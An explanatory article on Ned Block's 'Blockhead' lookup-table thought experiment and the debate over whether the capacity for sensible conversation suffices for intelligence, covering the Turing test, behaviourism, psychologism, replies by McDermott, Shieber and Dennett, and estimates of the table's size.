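# Blockhead and the lookup-table argument that behaviour can come apart from mind

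## Behaviour, intelligence and consciousness

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output, so that answering means finding the right row. A very small one for conversation might look like this:

| Remark typed in | Reply printed out |
|---|---|
| Good morning. | Good morning. Did you sleep well? |
| Is it raining? | It was when I came in. |
| What is seven times eight? | Fifty-six. |
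| Do you like poetry? | Some of it. I never finish the long ones. |

A computer with this table looks up the typed remark in the left-hand column and prints the reply beside it. It does no multiplication to reach "fifty-six", and it has never started a long poem. Anyone who types a fifth remark exposes it at once, because no row matches. But if a programmer added enough rows, and the rows took account of everything typed earlier, the table could in principle supply a sensible reply to whatever anybody typed for an hour. The computer would then converse like a person but might not have a mind.

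The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine of this kind and concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Other writers call the machine Blockhead, the giant lookup table (GLUT) or the humongous-table program. Block meant it as a counterexample to the view, which many philosophers and computer scientists found natural, that anything able to behave intelligently in every situation is thereby intelligent. If he was right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them thinks.

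### The Turing test

The best-known form of that view goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one about a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In today's usual version, a judge converses by keyboard with a machine and a person for a fixed time and must then say which is the machine. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. Block uses a one-hour test as his example.

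Turing offered success in the imitation game as a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and lose the game for that reason alone. Similarly, a man who tried to pass for a computer would lose because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), makes a comparison with breathing. Someone who breathes spontaneously is certainly alive, but a patient can be alive without doing so. An unintelligent machine that passed the test would therefore count against Turing's claim, but an intelligent one that failed would not.

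The Turing test depends on a judge, and judges are easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by searching for key words. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so it answers "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges may also be prejudiced, and mark down a machine that thinks because its style is machine-like. Block therefore removed the judge before introducing the lookup table. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define in purely behavioural terms what makes a series of replies "sensible", though he doubted that anyone could and called the supposition an enormous concession to his opponents. The Turing test then becomes the thesis that intelligence is a disposition to give sensible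 replies to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and psychologism

Classic behaviourists identified mental states with dispositions to behave. On a simple version of this view, wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when somebody offers it. Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the standard statement of the view, compared mental states to brittleness. Calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily and doesn't identify a hidden cause. Block's argument targets a narrower behaviourist claim, that having the right behavioural capacities is enough for intelligence.

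Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles among inputs, outputs and other internal states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces it with the example of a mousetrap, which is a mousetrap because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* gives a more exact model, a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two internal states, which can be called "needs ten" and "needs five". In "needs ten", a dime brings out a Coke, while a nickel brings out nothing and shifts the machine to "needs five". In "needs five", a nickel brings out a Coke, a dime brings out a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to "needs ten". This description defines both states completely without mentioning cogs or circuits. Functionalists don't think the Coke machine wants a dime, but they claim that wanting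 something is a state of this general sort in a system with a far more complicated organisation.

Functionalists differ from behaviourists because they define mental states partly by their relations to other internal states. Two systems are input-output equivalent if they would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. A behaviourist must attribute the same mental states to two such systems. A functionalist can find the required network of interacting states in one but not in the other, and so can agree with Block that a lookup table has no mind.

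Block uses the name "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. An example from Turing illustrates this view, although he used it for the opposite purpose. Turing observed that oral examiners ask follow-up questions to find out whether a candidate understands the subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". If a candidate had memorised an answer to every follow-up that any examiner could ask, no amount of questioning would expose him. A behaviourist about understanding would have to pass him, whereas a defender of psychologism could say that his answers show only a prodigious memory.

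Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing behaviour would disqualify that behaviour as intelligent. Block thought many philosophers rejected it because they took it to mean that minds must work the way human minds do. To correct this reading, he imagines Martians whose films we enjoy and who write for our journals. Psychologists discover that Martian and human minds differ as two engineering designs might, such as a system that draws inferences directly from English sentences and one that first translates them into logical notation. Denying the Martians intelligence because of this difference would be chauvinism, and psychologism does not require it.

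### What the older objections left standing

Block refined his opponents' thesis again by replacing dispositions with capacities. As a first approximation, a disposition is a list of conditionals of the form "if input *i* arrives, output *o* follows". A capacity adds an internal condition to each, giving "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* arrives, output *o* follows". A completely paralysed woman lacks the disposition to answer when asked the time, but she has the capacity, because she would answer if her nerves and muscles worked. A man who stays silent because he thinks it prudent also has the capacity. The account must limit which internal changes one may suppose. Block remarks in a note that surgeons in some possible world have given Jimmy Carter a womb, yet the actual Carter has no capacity to bear children. Block left the exact limit open and admitted that his account was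 sketchy.

Philosophers generally regarded two objections as fatal to behaviourism about pain, belief and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a desire leads to behaviour only in combination with other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will not take the cone if she believes it holds axle grease, or if she would rather not owe the giver a favour. So no list of conditionals about what she would do can define the desire without mentioning her beliefs and other desires. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. One can also imagine people who feel no pain but feign it perfectly. Pain behaviour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

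These arguments are harder to apply to intelligence. A clever person might play the fool for a lifetime, which shows that intelligence does not require a disposition to talk sensibly, though she would still have the capacity to do so. The reverse case does not carry over from pain. People who are not in pain can use their intelligence to feign it, but anything that could feign intelligence under every possible question would seem to need the thought it was pretending to have. Chisholm and Geach's point does not apply either, because it is hard to name a set of beliefs and desires that includes no intelligence and still yields sensible replies to everything.

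The claim that a capacity for sensible talk suffices for intelligence therefore survives the standard objections. A counterexample would have to replace the actor with something that produces the right words but has no mental states. Block's machine is an attempt at such a counterexample.

### Thought, understanding and feeling

By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than others, so even a dull person is fully intelligent in this sense, while a toaster is not intelligent at all. Understanding is more specific because it is always understanding of something. An intelligent person who knows only English and has memorised a set of replies in Chinese does not understand the conversation she is having. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, and sentient if it can have experiences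 that feel good or bad. It is at least conceivable that something could reason without feeling anything, or feel a good deal and hardly reason. A conclusion about whether something thinks therefore does not settle whether it has experiences, unless some further premise connects the two.

Block's other work gives a reason to treat intelligence and consciousness separately. In *Troubles with Functionalism* he imagines a billion people, each with a radio and a simple task, who jointly run an artificial body so that for an hour the whole system has the functional organisation of a human being. Unlike a lookup table, this system has internal states that act on one another much as a person's do. Block doubted that it had a mind, and especially that it had experiences. If scientific psychology came to identify remembering a fact with storing a sentence-like item, a system of this sort that stored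 the item could fairly be said to remember the fact. He saw no comparable theory for the feel of a pain or the look of red. It also seems possible for two people to have the same functional organisation while red things look to one of them the way green things look to the other, and he could find no such swap for beliefs.

In a 1949 lecture, Geoffrey Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that if we must be a machine to know that it thinks, we must also be another person to know that they think, and nobody lives by that principle. He accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but thought we could judge whether machines can do well in his imitation game without solving it. McDermott (2013), a later critic of Block, is similarly careful in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The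 Turing Test*, where he asks readers to keep open the possibility of a computational model of the mind that covers at least its "nonphenomenological" properties, meaning those that don't involve felt experience.

### Two kinds of possibility

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Gravity that weakens with the cube of distance is logically possible but physically impossible. A lookup table covering an hour of conversation would be so large that it is very doubtful one could physically exist. Whether that matters depends on the claim being challenged. A claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold in every possible case, just as every possible bachelor is unmarried, so one coherent description of a mindless thing with the right capacity refutes it. Block held that behaviourists were making this kind of conceptual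 claim, and that he therefore needed to show only that such a thing is logically possible.

Copeland replies on Turing's behalf that Turing proposed a criterion of thinking for use in the actual world, not a definition, so a machine that exists only in some remote possible world does not count against it. McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining anything but says he does not see what difference the possible worlds make. Copeland has the stronger case about what Turing meant, since Turing himself remarked that a machine might think and still fail the test. But Copeland's reply defends only the test, not the behaviourist theory that Block set out to refute.

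### The argument before 1981

The idea is 25 years older than Block's 1981 paper. In their 1956 preface to *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected to Turing that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input, look up each reply in a "dictionary", and so meet his standard without thinking in any ordinary sense. They added that a definition of thinking must include how the machine arrives at its responses, which is essentially psychologism. The same volume contains James Culbertson's "Some Uneconomical Robots", which describes automata that could show any specified behaviour if there were no limit on the number of components. Block gave talks on his version from 1977 and included a sketch of the machine in the 1978 printing of *Troubles with Functionalism*, though McDermott noticed that the condensed version in a 1980 anthology omits the table.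 Block's 1981 paper gave the first thorough treatment, constructing the machine step by step and replying to eight main objections.

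## Block's machine and the argument built on it

Block gave two designs for his machine. The string version searches a list of whole conversations, and the tree version follows a branching diagram with one stored reply to each possible remark. Both rely on the fact that only finitely many conversations fit into an hour.

### The string version

A keyboard has a fixed number of keys, and typing speed is limited. With *k* keys and time for at most *n* keystrokes in an hour, a person could type any of *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ different sequences, an enormous but finite number. Block calls a string of sentences "typable" if a typist could type it in an hour or less.

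Most typable strings are gibberish. The programmers keep only those that read as a conversation in which one party always makes sense. Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge goes first and that each party types one sentence per turn. A string then counts as "sensible" if every even-numbered sentence is a reasonable thing to say at that point. The odd-numbered sentences can be anything, because the judge is free to talk rubbish. The standard for the replies is loose too: if the judge opens with "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense is a sensible answer. Block imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, compiling the list over a long time. The team needs imagination and judgement to decide what to keep, but the machine needs neither to use the list. It works like this:

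1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one of them at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence.

The machine carries on in this way until the hour is up. The search never fails, because there is always something sensible to say next and the list contains every sensible string. The machine only compares sequences of characters and never analyses a sentence.

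McDermott adds two details that the design needs. The first is a marker between turns, because without one the same string of words could be divided into several different conversations. The second is a time in milliseconds, stored beside each character of every reply. Most people can add 347 and 702 faster than they can divide 40,803 by 203, so a machine that paused equally long before both answers would be recognizable as a machine.

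### The tree version

For the tree version, the programmers write down every possible opening remark and just one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type in the time remaining, again with one reply to each remark, and continue until the tree covers the whole hour. A conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. The example below shows a tree for two turns, with only two remarks open to the judge at each turn. The two replies that mention a nephew come from *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995).

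| First remark | Stored reply | Second remark | Stored reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain general relativity. | Ask my nephew, he's the professor. | What does he teach? | Philosophy. I never found out what it was for. |
| Explain general relativity. | Ask my nephew, he's the professor. | xyxyxyxyxyxyxy! | My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages. |
| Is it raining? | It was when I came in. | What does he teach? | What does who teach? |
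| Is it raining? | It was when I came in. | xyxyxyxyxyxyxy! | Oh dear, have I broken it? |

Each row is one path through the tree. The answer to "What does he teach?" depends on how the conversation began, because the programmers wrote each reply to fit what had already been said. The machine's only record of the nephew is its position in the tree, and the replies below that position suit a conversation in which somebody has mentioned him.

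Storing this example as whole conversations takes four strings of four sentences each, or sixteen sentences. The tree stores each shared opening only once, so it needs just twelve sentences, six of which are replies. McDermott shows that the tree is still a lookup table in the ordinary sense. The judge's remarks so far completely determine the next reply, so those remarks can go in a left-hand column and the reply in a right-hand column. Game theorists would call the result a pure strategy, a complete set of instructions that covers every situation the player could face.

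The string version chooses at random, so it may answer the same opening differently on different days. The tree version always gives the same answer, so two judges who compared notes could identify it as a machine. McDermott therefore makes it a condition of the argument that judges do not confer before they decide.

The replies along each path through the tree also have to be consistent with one another. A speaker who mentions her nephew in the second minute cannot claim in the fortieth that she has no relatives. Block suggests that the programmers imitate a definite person with a definite history, and he proposes his Aunt Bertha (Aunt Bubbles in the 1995 version), whose errant nephew has brought her to a teletype and asked her to answer "silly" questions. Once they have chosen a character, the programmers know what the speaker remembers, what she would find funny and what she doesn't know.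 McDermott points out that different branches could still have different personalities, because a judge only ever sees one branch.

### From the machine to psychologism

Block's argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The machine has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks that fits into the test.
2. The way it processes information shows that it has no intelligence.
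3. So the capacity to give sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how it is produced.

The word "capacity" in the first premise rules out luck. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Shieber (2007) considers a machine that types at random. It has a minute chance of passing a test, and nobody would call it intelligent if it did. But it would fail nearly every other test, so a behaviourist can dismiss it by requiring a general capacity instead of a single success. Block's machine meets this requirement because it also stores replies to every remark the judge might have made but didn't. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but defends the Turing test because such a table could not fit into the physical universe.

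The second premise is harder to establish. Block's reason is that the machine's processing is of the most elementary kind. He says intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits he can't say much more. He thinks he doesn't have to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no theory of life. This argument is fair as long as the lookup table's lack of intelligence is as obvious as the paper clips' lack of life. McDermott, for one, denies that it is.

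Block himself repaired the step from 3 to 4. Psychologism is a claim about two systems with identical behavioural capacities, but a machine that merely talks sensibly might not have the same capacities as any actual person, and Block conceded that he had not shown quite what he had claimed. He therefore had the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. Then Aunt Bertha and the machine would have the same capacities for an hour's typed conversation, and a behaviourist would have no grounds for treating them differently.

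Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but rejects the fourth step. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a behaviourist can accept Block's verdict and remain a behaviourist. But the objection requires a relevant difference between the machine's linguistic behaviour and Aunt Bertha's, and Block stipulates that both would give the same reply to any remark typed during the hour. The difference would have to lie beyond the hour or outside the typed exchange, and Block tries to remove such differences with the longer tests and the robot discussed below.

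The conclusion rules out only one way of producing sensible talk, so Block's Martians still count as intelligent. Block did not claim that every unintelligent system that could pass the test must work like a table. He thought that some machines that simulate a person by quite different means might also lack intelligence, so he doubted that all these unintelligent systems would share any interesting kind of processing.

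Block's argument also doesn't show that no computer program can be intelligent. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concluded that running a program can never amount to understanding. Block disagreed, and wrote in a note to the 1981 paper that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. In 1995 he explained that his machine counts against a claim about our everyday concept of intelligence, whereas the view that thinking is symbol processing is an empirical theory, which nobody can refute just by describing an odd machine. Block objects to how little his machine does with symbols, not to the fact that it manipulates them.

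### Chess players, radios and memorisers

Block supports his verdict with simpler cases in which a performance is intelligent but the performer deserves no credit for it. In one, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so in effect they are playing each other. Jones got the trick from a comic book, and the philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.

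Computer scientists know this trick as a security problem. Shieber compares it to the "mafia fraud", in which an impostor who lacks a secret key passes as its owner by forwarding every challenge to the real owner and sending back the answers. Shieber's shorter paper, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), applies the idea to conversation. A machine that could not pass a Turing test by itself might pass one by simultaneously acting as the judge in a second test and relaying messages between the two.

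A two-way radio is a simpler example. If there is an intelligent person at the other end, the radio gives sensible answers to almost anything one says to it, but it gives none once that person leaves. Jones, likewise, could not play good chess without his grandmasters. A behaviourist can therefore say that neither the radio nor Jones ever had the relevant capacity. Block agreed about the radio, but said that his machine is different because no signal from the judge ever reaches the people who thought up the replies. They finished their work before the conversation began, and the machine can answer without them.

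McDermott denies that this difference matters. He imagines an actor who answers the judge over a line while pretending to be Aunt Bertha, which is plainly cheating. He then replaces the actor with a crowd, each of whom records an answer to one possible next remark. When the remark arrives, the judge gets the appropriate recording and the crowd starts on the next turn. Larger crowds could stay two or three turns ahead, and a large enough crowd could record the entire tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine. He concludes that a table written by people is only a recording of their mental states and should not be allowed to take the test.

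There does seem to be such a point, however. In every case but the last, the actors find out what the judge has said and use it to decide what to prepare next. The delay grows gradually along McDermott's series, but the flow of information from the judge to the actors stops at the last case, and Block's distinction depended on that flow. Block could also avoid the dispute. He remarked in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Such a table would have no authors whose thoughts it could pass on, so the case against its intelligence would have to rest on its processing alone.

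The third comparison is with somebody who has memorised Chinese replies without understanding Chinese. Block also mentions a mnemonist studied by the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria, a man with an extraordinary memory. A dull person with a memory like that could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if brilliant philosophers had supplied the strings. Unlike Jones, the memoriser can perform without help. But Block points out that the memoriser has a mind, because he wants to seem clever and has thought of memorising strings as a way to do it. So the example shows only that a person can have a capacity for intelligent talk when the intelligence is somebody else's. For a counterexample to behaviourism, Block needed something that could perform independently, like the memoriser, but was mindless, like the radio.

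### Programmers, definitions and current events

Block says that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. One might object that people could say this about any program, but Block replies that he relies on no such principle. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, they will probably give it general methods for learning and solving problems. What it then works out will be its own achievement, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents deserve much of the credit. The table is different because its programmers thought of every reply individually. If it makes a clever pun, one of them can say, "Jones thought of that pun". McDermott rejects Block's conclusion but agrees with him here. A game-playing program may discover a forced win too deep for its programmer to see, so the discovery cannot have been the programmer's idea.

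A second objection is that Block may simply be giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about internal processing, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block answers that the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. We can stop calling Jones a genius once we learn how he chose his moves, without redefining the word. Block also appeals to Hilary Putnam's account of natural-kind terms, or words for kinds of thing found in nature. A lump of yellow metal can pass every everyday test for gold and still turn out not to be gold, because its inner nature differs from that of the other samples. We have then learned something about the lump, and the meaning of "gold" hasn't changed.

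The appeal to Putnam creates a problem. If "intelligence" names whatever kind of processing goes on in human heads, then the Martians may not be intelligent, and they could retort that we lack *their* kind, which Block calls "shmintelligence". Block replies that he rules out the machine because it lacks rich processing, not merely because its processing differs from ours. That answers the charge of chauvinism, but it means the comparison with gold adds little to his argument. The chess example makes the point about meaning well enough without it.

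The objection from current events is easier to answer. If the programmers finished the table last year, it contains nothing useful about last week's news. Block replies that not knowing the news does not show a lack of intelligence. The programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or they could update the table periodically, which would be much more work. McDermott suspects that Block underestimated the work. A team of any ordinary size would have had to start thousands or millions of years ago, so the Aunt Bertha it simulated might never have heard of agriculture. But this is a difficulty about building the table, since a table that came into existence by accident could contain this morning's headlines.

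### Tests without a fixed length

The programmers have to know how long the test will last, because the table covers only an hour of conversation. An examiner could exploit this by choosing the length at random, or by continuing until the machine ran out of replies. Block's first answer is that people can't continue indefinitely either. Few of us could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. Even if medicine abolished old age, accidents would eventually kill everyone, and the programmers could make the table long enough to last for the median human lifespan. A behaviourist who requires the capacity to continue for any length of time is therefore setting a standard that no human meets.

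The natural reply is that death and boredom are irrelevant. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that we have the capacity, or "competence", to understand sentences of any length, even though distraction and limited memory restrict our actual performance. Similarly, a person with unlimited memory and an unfailing wish to pass the test might be able to converse for ever, while the table would still stop at its last row. Block accepts this contrast, and in the 1995 paper he calls it a very important difference between the machine and a real person. But he argues that a behaviourist cannot use it, because describing the idealised person requires separating the mechanisms that handle language from memory and motivation, then supposing that only the last two change. Anyone who does this is already explaining intelligence by its internal machinery.

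A more careful behaviourist could idealise less and remove only the natural causes of death. There would then be no limit on how long a person might continue, whereas every table would still have a last row. Block replies that if human beings cannot erase long-term memories, their memories will eventually fill up and normal conversation will cease. Creatures who became senile after two hundred years for this reason would still have been intelligent before that. If the behaviourist adds an erasing mechanism to his definition, the definition again refers to internal machinery.

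Block also describes tables that never run out. If human memory holds at most two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could join the end of each string to its beginning, so that the conversation repeats every thousand years. No human judge would notice the repetition, though a creature with a better memory would. The programmers could also keep adding to the strings during the conversation, without seeing what the judge has typed. It is even logically possible for the new strings to appear by themselves.

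Block's most effective answer is the table that keeps growing. His remarks about death and memory show only that human beings are limited too, and a behaviourist could respond that an unlimited capacity is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. A table that never stops growing has that unlimited capacity, yet it still produces each reply only by searching for a matching string. It is stranger than the original machine because its contents are never complete, but it is not contradictory.

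### From typed conversation to a whole robot

So far the machine can only type. A behaviourist might reasonably say that intelligence also shows in finding one's way home or catching a ball, so a test of conversation can't capture all of it. Block therefore extended the table to a robot that would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. The typed version worked because only finitely many remarks fit into an hour. The robot would likewise work only if there were finitely many possible inputs to its senses.

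Light and pressure seem to vary continuously, which would make the number of possible inputs infinite. Block answers, on empirical grounds, that our senses do not respond to infinitely fine differences. A film over all your sense organs could round every stimulus to a fixed number of decimal places, turning 0.111… into 0.11. If the rounding were fine enough, Block claims, it would make no difference to your mind or your behaviour. The programmers could then use the rounded values as inputs, and only finitely many would be possible in any finite time.

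Block preferred an argument that does not depend on human physiology. In it, the Martians are colour-blind and have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A picture with *n* dots can take 2ⁿ forms, so a sequence of *t* pictures can take 2ⁿᵗ forms, again an enormous but finite number. Nobody would deny the Martians' intelligence just because their eyes worked this way. So an intelligent being could have only finitely many possible experiences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. To refute a general behaviourism about intelligence, Block needs only a table that matches one such being, human or not.

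In a textbook passage that McDermott quotes, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a "game-of-life" tree of this kind for a human being. It begins with every combination of light, pressure and gravity that could affect the body's surface in the first moment of life. McDermott thinks that they and Block make this sound too easy. If the tree covers only what could physically happen, its programmers need to know a good deal about the world around the robot. They might have to supply a comment on a jet passing overhead, and for a game of ping-pong they would have to predict an opponent's moves. If the tree instead covers every mathematically possible sequence of inputs, nearly all of it deals with universes that look like white noise, and McDermott says he can no longer conceive of it. But a person whose eyes suddenly received white noise would still do something, such as shout or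 sit down, and the programmers would only have to write that down. McDermott's examples make the robot much harder to picture than the typing machine, but they do not reveal a contradiction in it. He also expects that if the table has mental states in the typed test, it will have them in the robot too.

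## How large the table would be, and whether its size matters

The table for a robot is hard even to specify, but the size of the table for an hour's typing is easy to estimate, and Block did so roughly. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had calculated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, arbitrarily as he admitted, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long test uses about a hundred. The number of possible strings is then 10¹⁵ to the hundredth power, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

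The size of the table hardly matters if sensible conversation is supposed to define intelligence, but it matters a great deal if sensible conversation is only evidence of intelligence.

### Counting the replies

The tree version needs far fewer entries, because it branches only when the judge speaks. With 10¹⁵ possible remarks at each turn, the number of replies grows like this:

| Remarks by the judge | Replies in the tree |
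|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 (an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

At a hundred characters each, the replies to the first remark would fill about a hundred thousand one-terabyte disks, and the replies to the second would fill 10²⁰. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much information the universe can hold by counting the distinct quantum states it could be in. Shieber reports the estimate as about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. A bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each row of the table needs at least one. The table would therefore reach the lower figure after six remarks and the higher one after eight, less than ten minutes into the test.

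Block's estimate is too high in one respect, since most sequences of a hundred meaningful sentences don't make a conversation, but it also omits the nonsense a judge may type, to which the machine must still have a reply ready. McDermott therefore counted what a judge could type. With 95 characters to choose from, including the space, there are about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible remarks of 500 characters, nearly all of them gibberish. To reduce the number, he limited the judge to 85 words, taken mostly from the 10,000 most common in English, with up to 40 characters for names and invented words and up to 10 punctuation marks. That still leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn, far more than Block's 10¹⁵, because McDermott's remarks are longer and don't have to make sense.

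For comparison, McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres, and physicists doubt that anything could store information on a smaller scale. Even with one row in every cube, the universe could not hold the replies to the judge's first remark. McDermott estimates that the whole tree, for a conversation of about fifty exchanges, would have 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. The factors he gives multiply to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

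### Logical possibility and divisible matter

These figures did not trouble Block, because a logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition. But a behaviourist might instead present the link between intelligence and sensible talk as a basic law of psychology, or as a tidier version of the everyday concept that will prove useful in future theories. A table that could never exist would then seem irrelevant, just as an imaginary world with different gravity does not refute Newton.

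Block replied that nobody had given any reason to expect psychologists to find the proposal useful. He also argued that the laws that rule out the table belong to physics, not psychology, since they concern how much information fits into a space and how fast a signal can cross it. If physics were different and human psychology the same, the table could exist alongside ordinary people. If it still lacked intelligence, the supposed law of psychology would be false in a world where all our real psychological laws were true. In a note, Block answered the objection that the laws of thought would also be different in a world where storage was so much easier. He said that easier storage changes only how easily something can *simulate* thought. This reply assumes that the table does not think, so the argument does not independently support his view that it lacks intelligence.

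Block also suggested that the table might be physically possible. Physicists have repeatedly discovered that supposedly elementary particles have parts, and if matter is infinitely divisible in some region of the universe, a space the size of a human head could hold any amount of information. He even imagined that creatures the size of electrons might compile the table for us. Shieber answers that current physics excludes this. According to the holographic principle, which comes from research on quantum gravity, the information in a region cannot exceed a limit that depends on the region's surface area, however finely its matter divides. The principle rules out Block's suggestion but doesn't affect his main reply, because it is a law of nature and not of logic.

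### Dennett's amendment

Daniel Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, proposed amending the definition of intelligence to take account of the size problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had described the task of intelligence as averting an "exponential explosion" of search, in which each step multiplies the work, perhaps by ten. Under Dennett's amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks by a method that averts this explosion.

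Block first pointed out that anyone who accepts the amendment accepts psychologism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies. He then asked what "averts" means. If a method only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a compact version of the table might manage it, and Dennett would have to call that table intelligent. But if the method has to avoid exponential growth altogether, our own brains may not qualify, because they, like many AI programs, may rely on methods that would explode on longer tasks and that work only because the tasks we face are short enough.

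The estimates make a table of manageable size look unlikely. Block suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, with its 850-word vocabulary. He also noted that the machine need only do as well as ordinary people, who misread remarks, get bored and ramble. But for fifty remarks to fit into 10¹²⁰ bits, the judge could have only about 250 possible remarks at each turn, since 250⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹²⁰. Basic English would give the judge 850 even if every remark were a single word. Tables for very restricted dialogues are feasible, but they could not pass an open test.

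Block also suggested a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. He admitted that such tricks only delay the combinatorial explosion, because the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". McDermott replies that no short list of tricks would reduce 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ by much. A program that shrank the table substantially and still passed the test would be a different machine, and we could not assume that it was as trivial as the original.

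The worry that human beings might fail Dennett's condition depends on the word "search". Shieber observes that it is the storage of Block's machine that grows exponentially. To find the next reply in the tree, the machine only has to follow one more branch, so a condition on search alone might not exclude the tree version. Shieber instead requires that the system's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He denies that this condition is arbitrary, because it is a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorised its answers.

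People appear to meet Shieber's condition easily. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, says the human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If every synapse stored one bit, the brain could hold a table with 10¹⁴ one-bit rows. Shieber estimates that each word of English conveys about five bits, so a table of that size would cover only about nine words from the judge. Storing a thousand bits in every synapse would add only two words. Since people can talk for hours, they cannot be using a table of this kind, whether or not their search methods would need exponentially growing resources on some harder task.

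Block also objected that a patched definition invites new counterexamples. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every elementary particle in your body and works out from this what your fingers would type. For simplicity, he assumed Newtonian mechanics. The computer could simulate a decade with the same apparatus it used for an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations, so nothing would have to grow exponentially. Block thought this computer would mimic your philosophising without doing any philosophy. He described similar machines that worked from a theory of your neurons or of your psychology.

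These simulators are less persuasive counterexamples than the table. Block called them only "arguably" unintelligent and sketched only part of an argument for this, and Shieber reports that Block later thought he had gone too far. Many people who would readily deny that a giant list of replies is intelligent would hesitate to say the same of a working model of a whole brain. So the amended definition avoids the table counterexample, though only by accepting psychologism, and a critic would need another counterexample that is equally convincing.

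### Sensible talk as evidence

A defender of the Turing test who stops treating it as a definition can make better use of the table's size. Copeland, writing with Diane Proudfoot in a 2009 passage that McDermott quotes, again limits Turing's claim to the actual world. Evidence normally works this way. A tracker who finds a line of bear prints infers that a bear has passed, even though falling rocks could conceivably leave the same marks.

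Block had an answer even to this more modest claim. If intelligence and sensible talk always go together in our world, something presumably explains why. Perhaps intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and anything with that structure can also talk sensibly. Block says we should then identify intelligence with the structure and not with the talk. But anyone who treats talk as evidence of intelligence can agree, because they don't identify the two.

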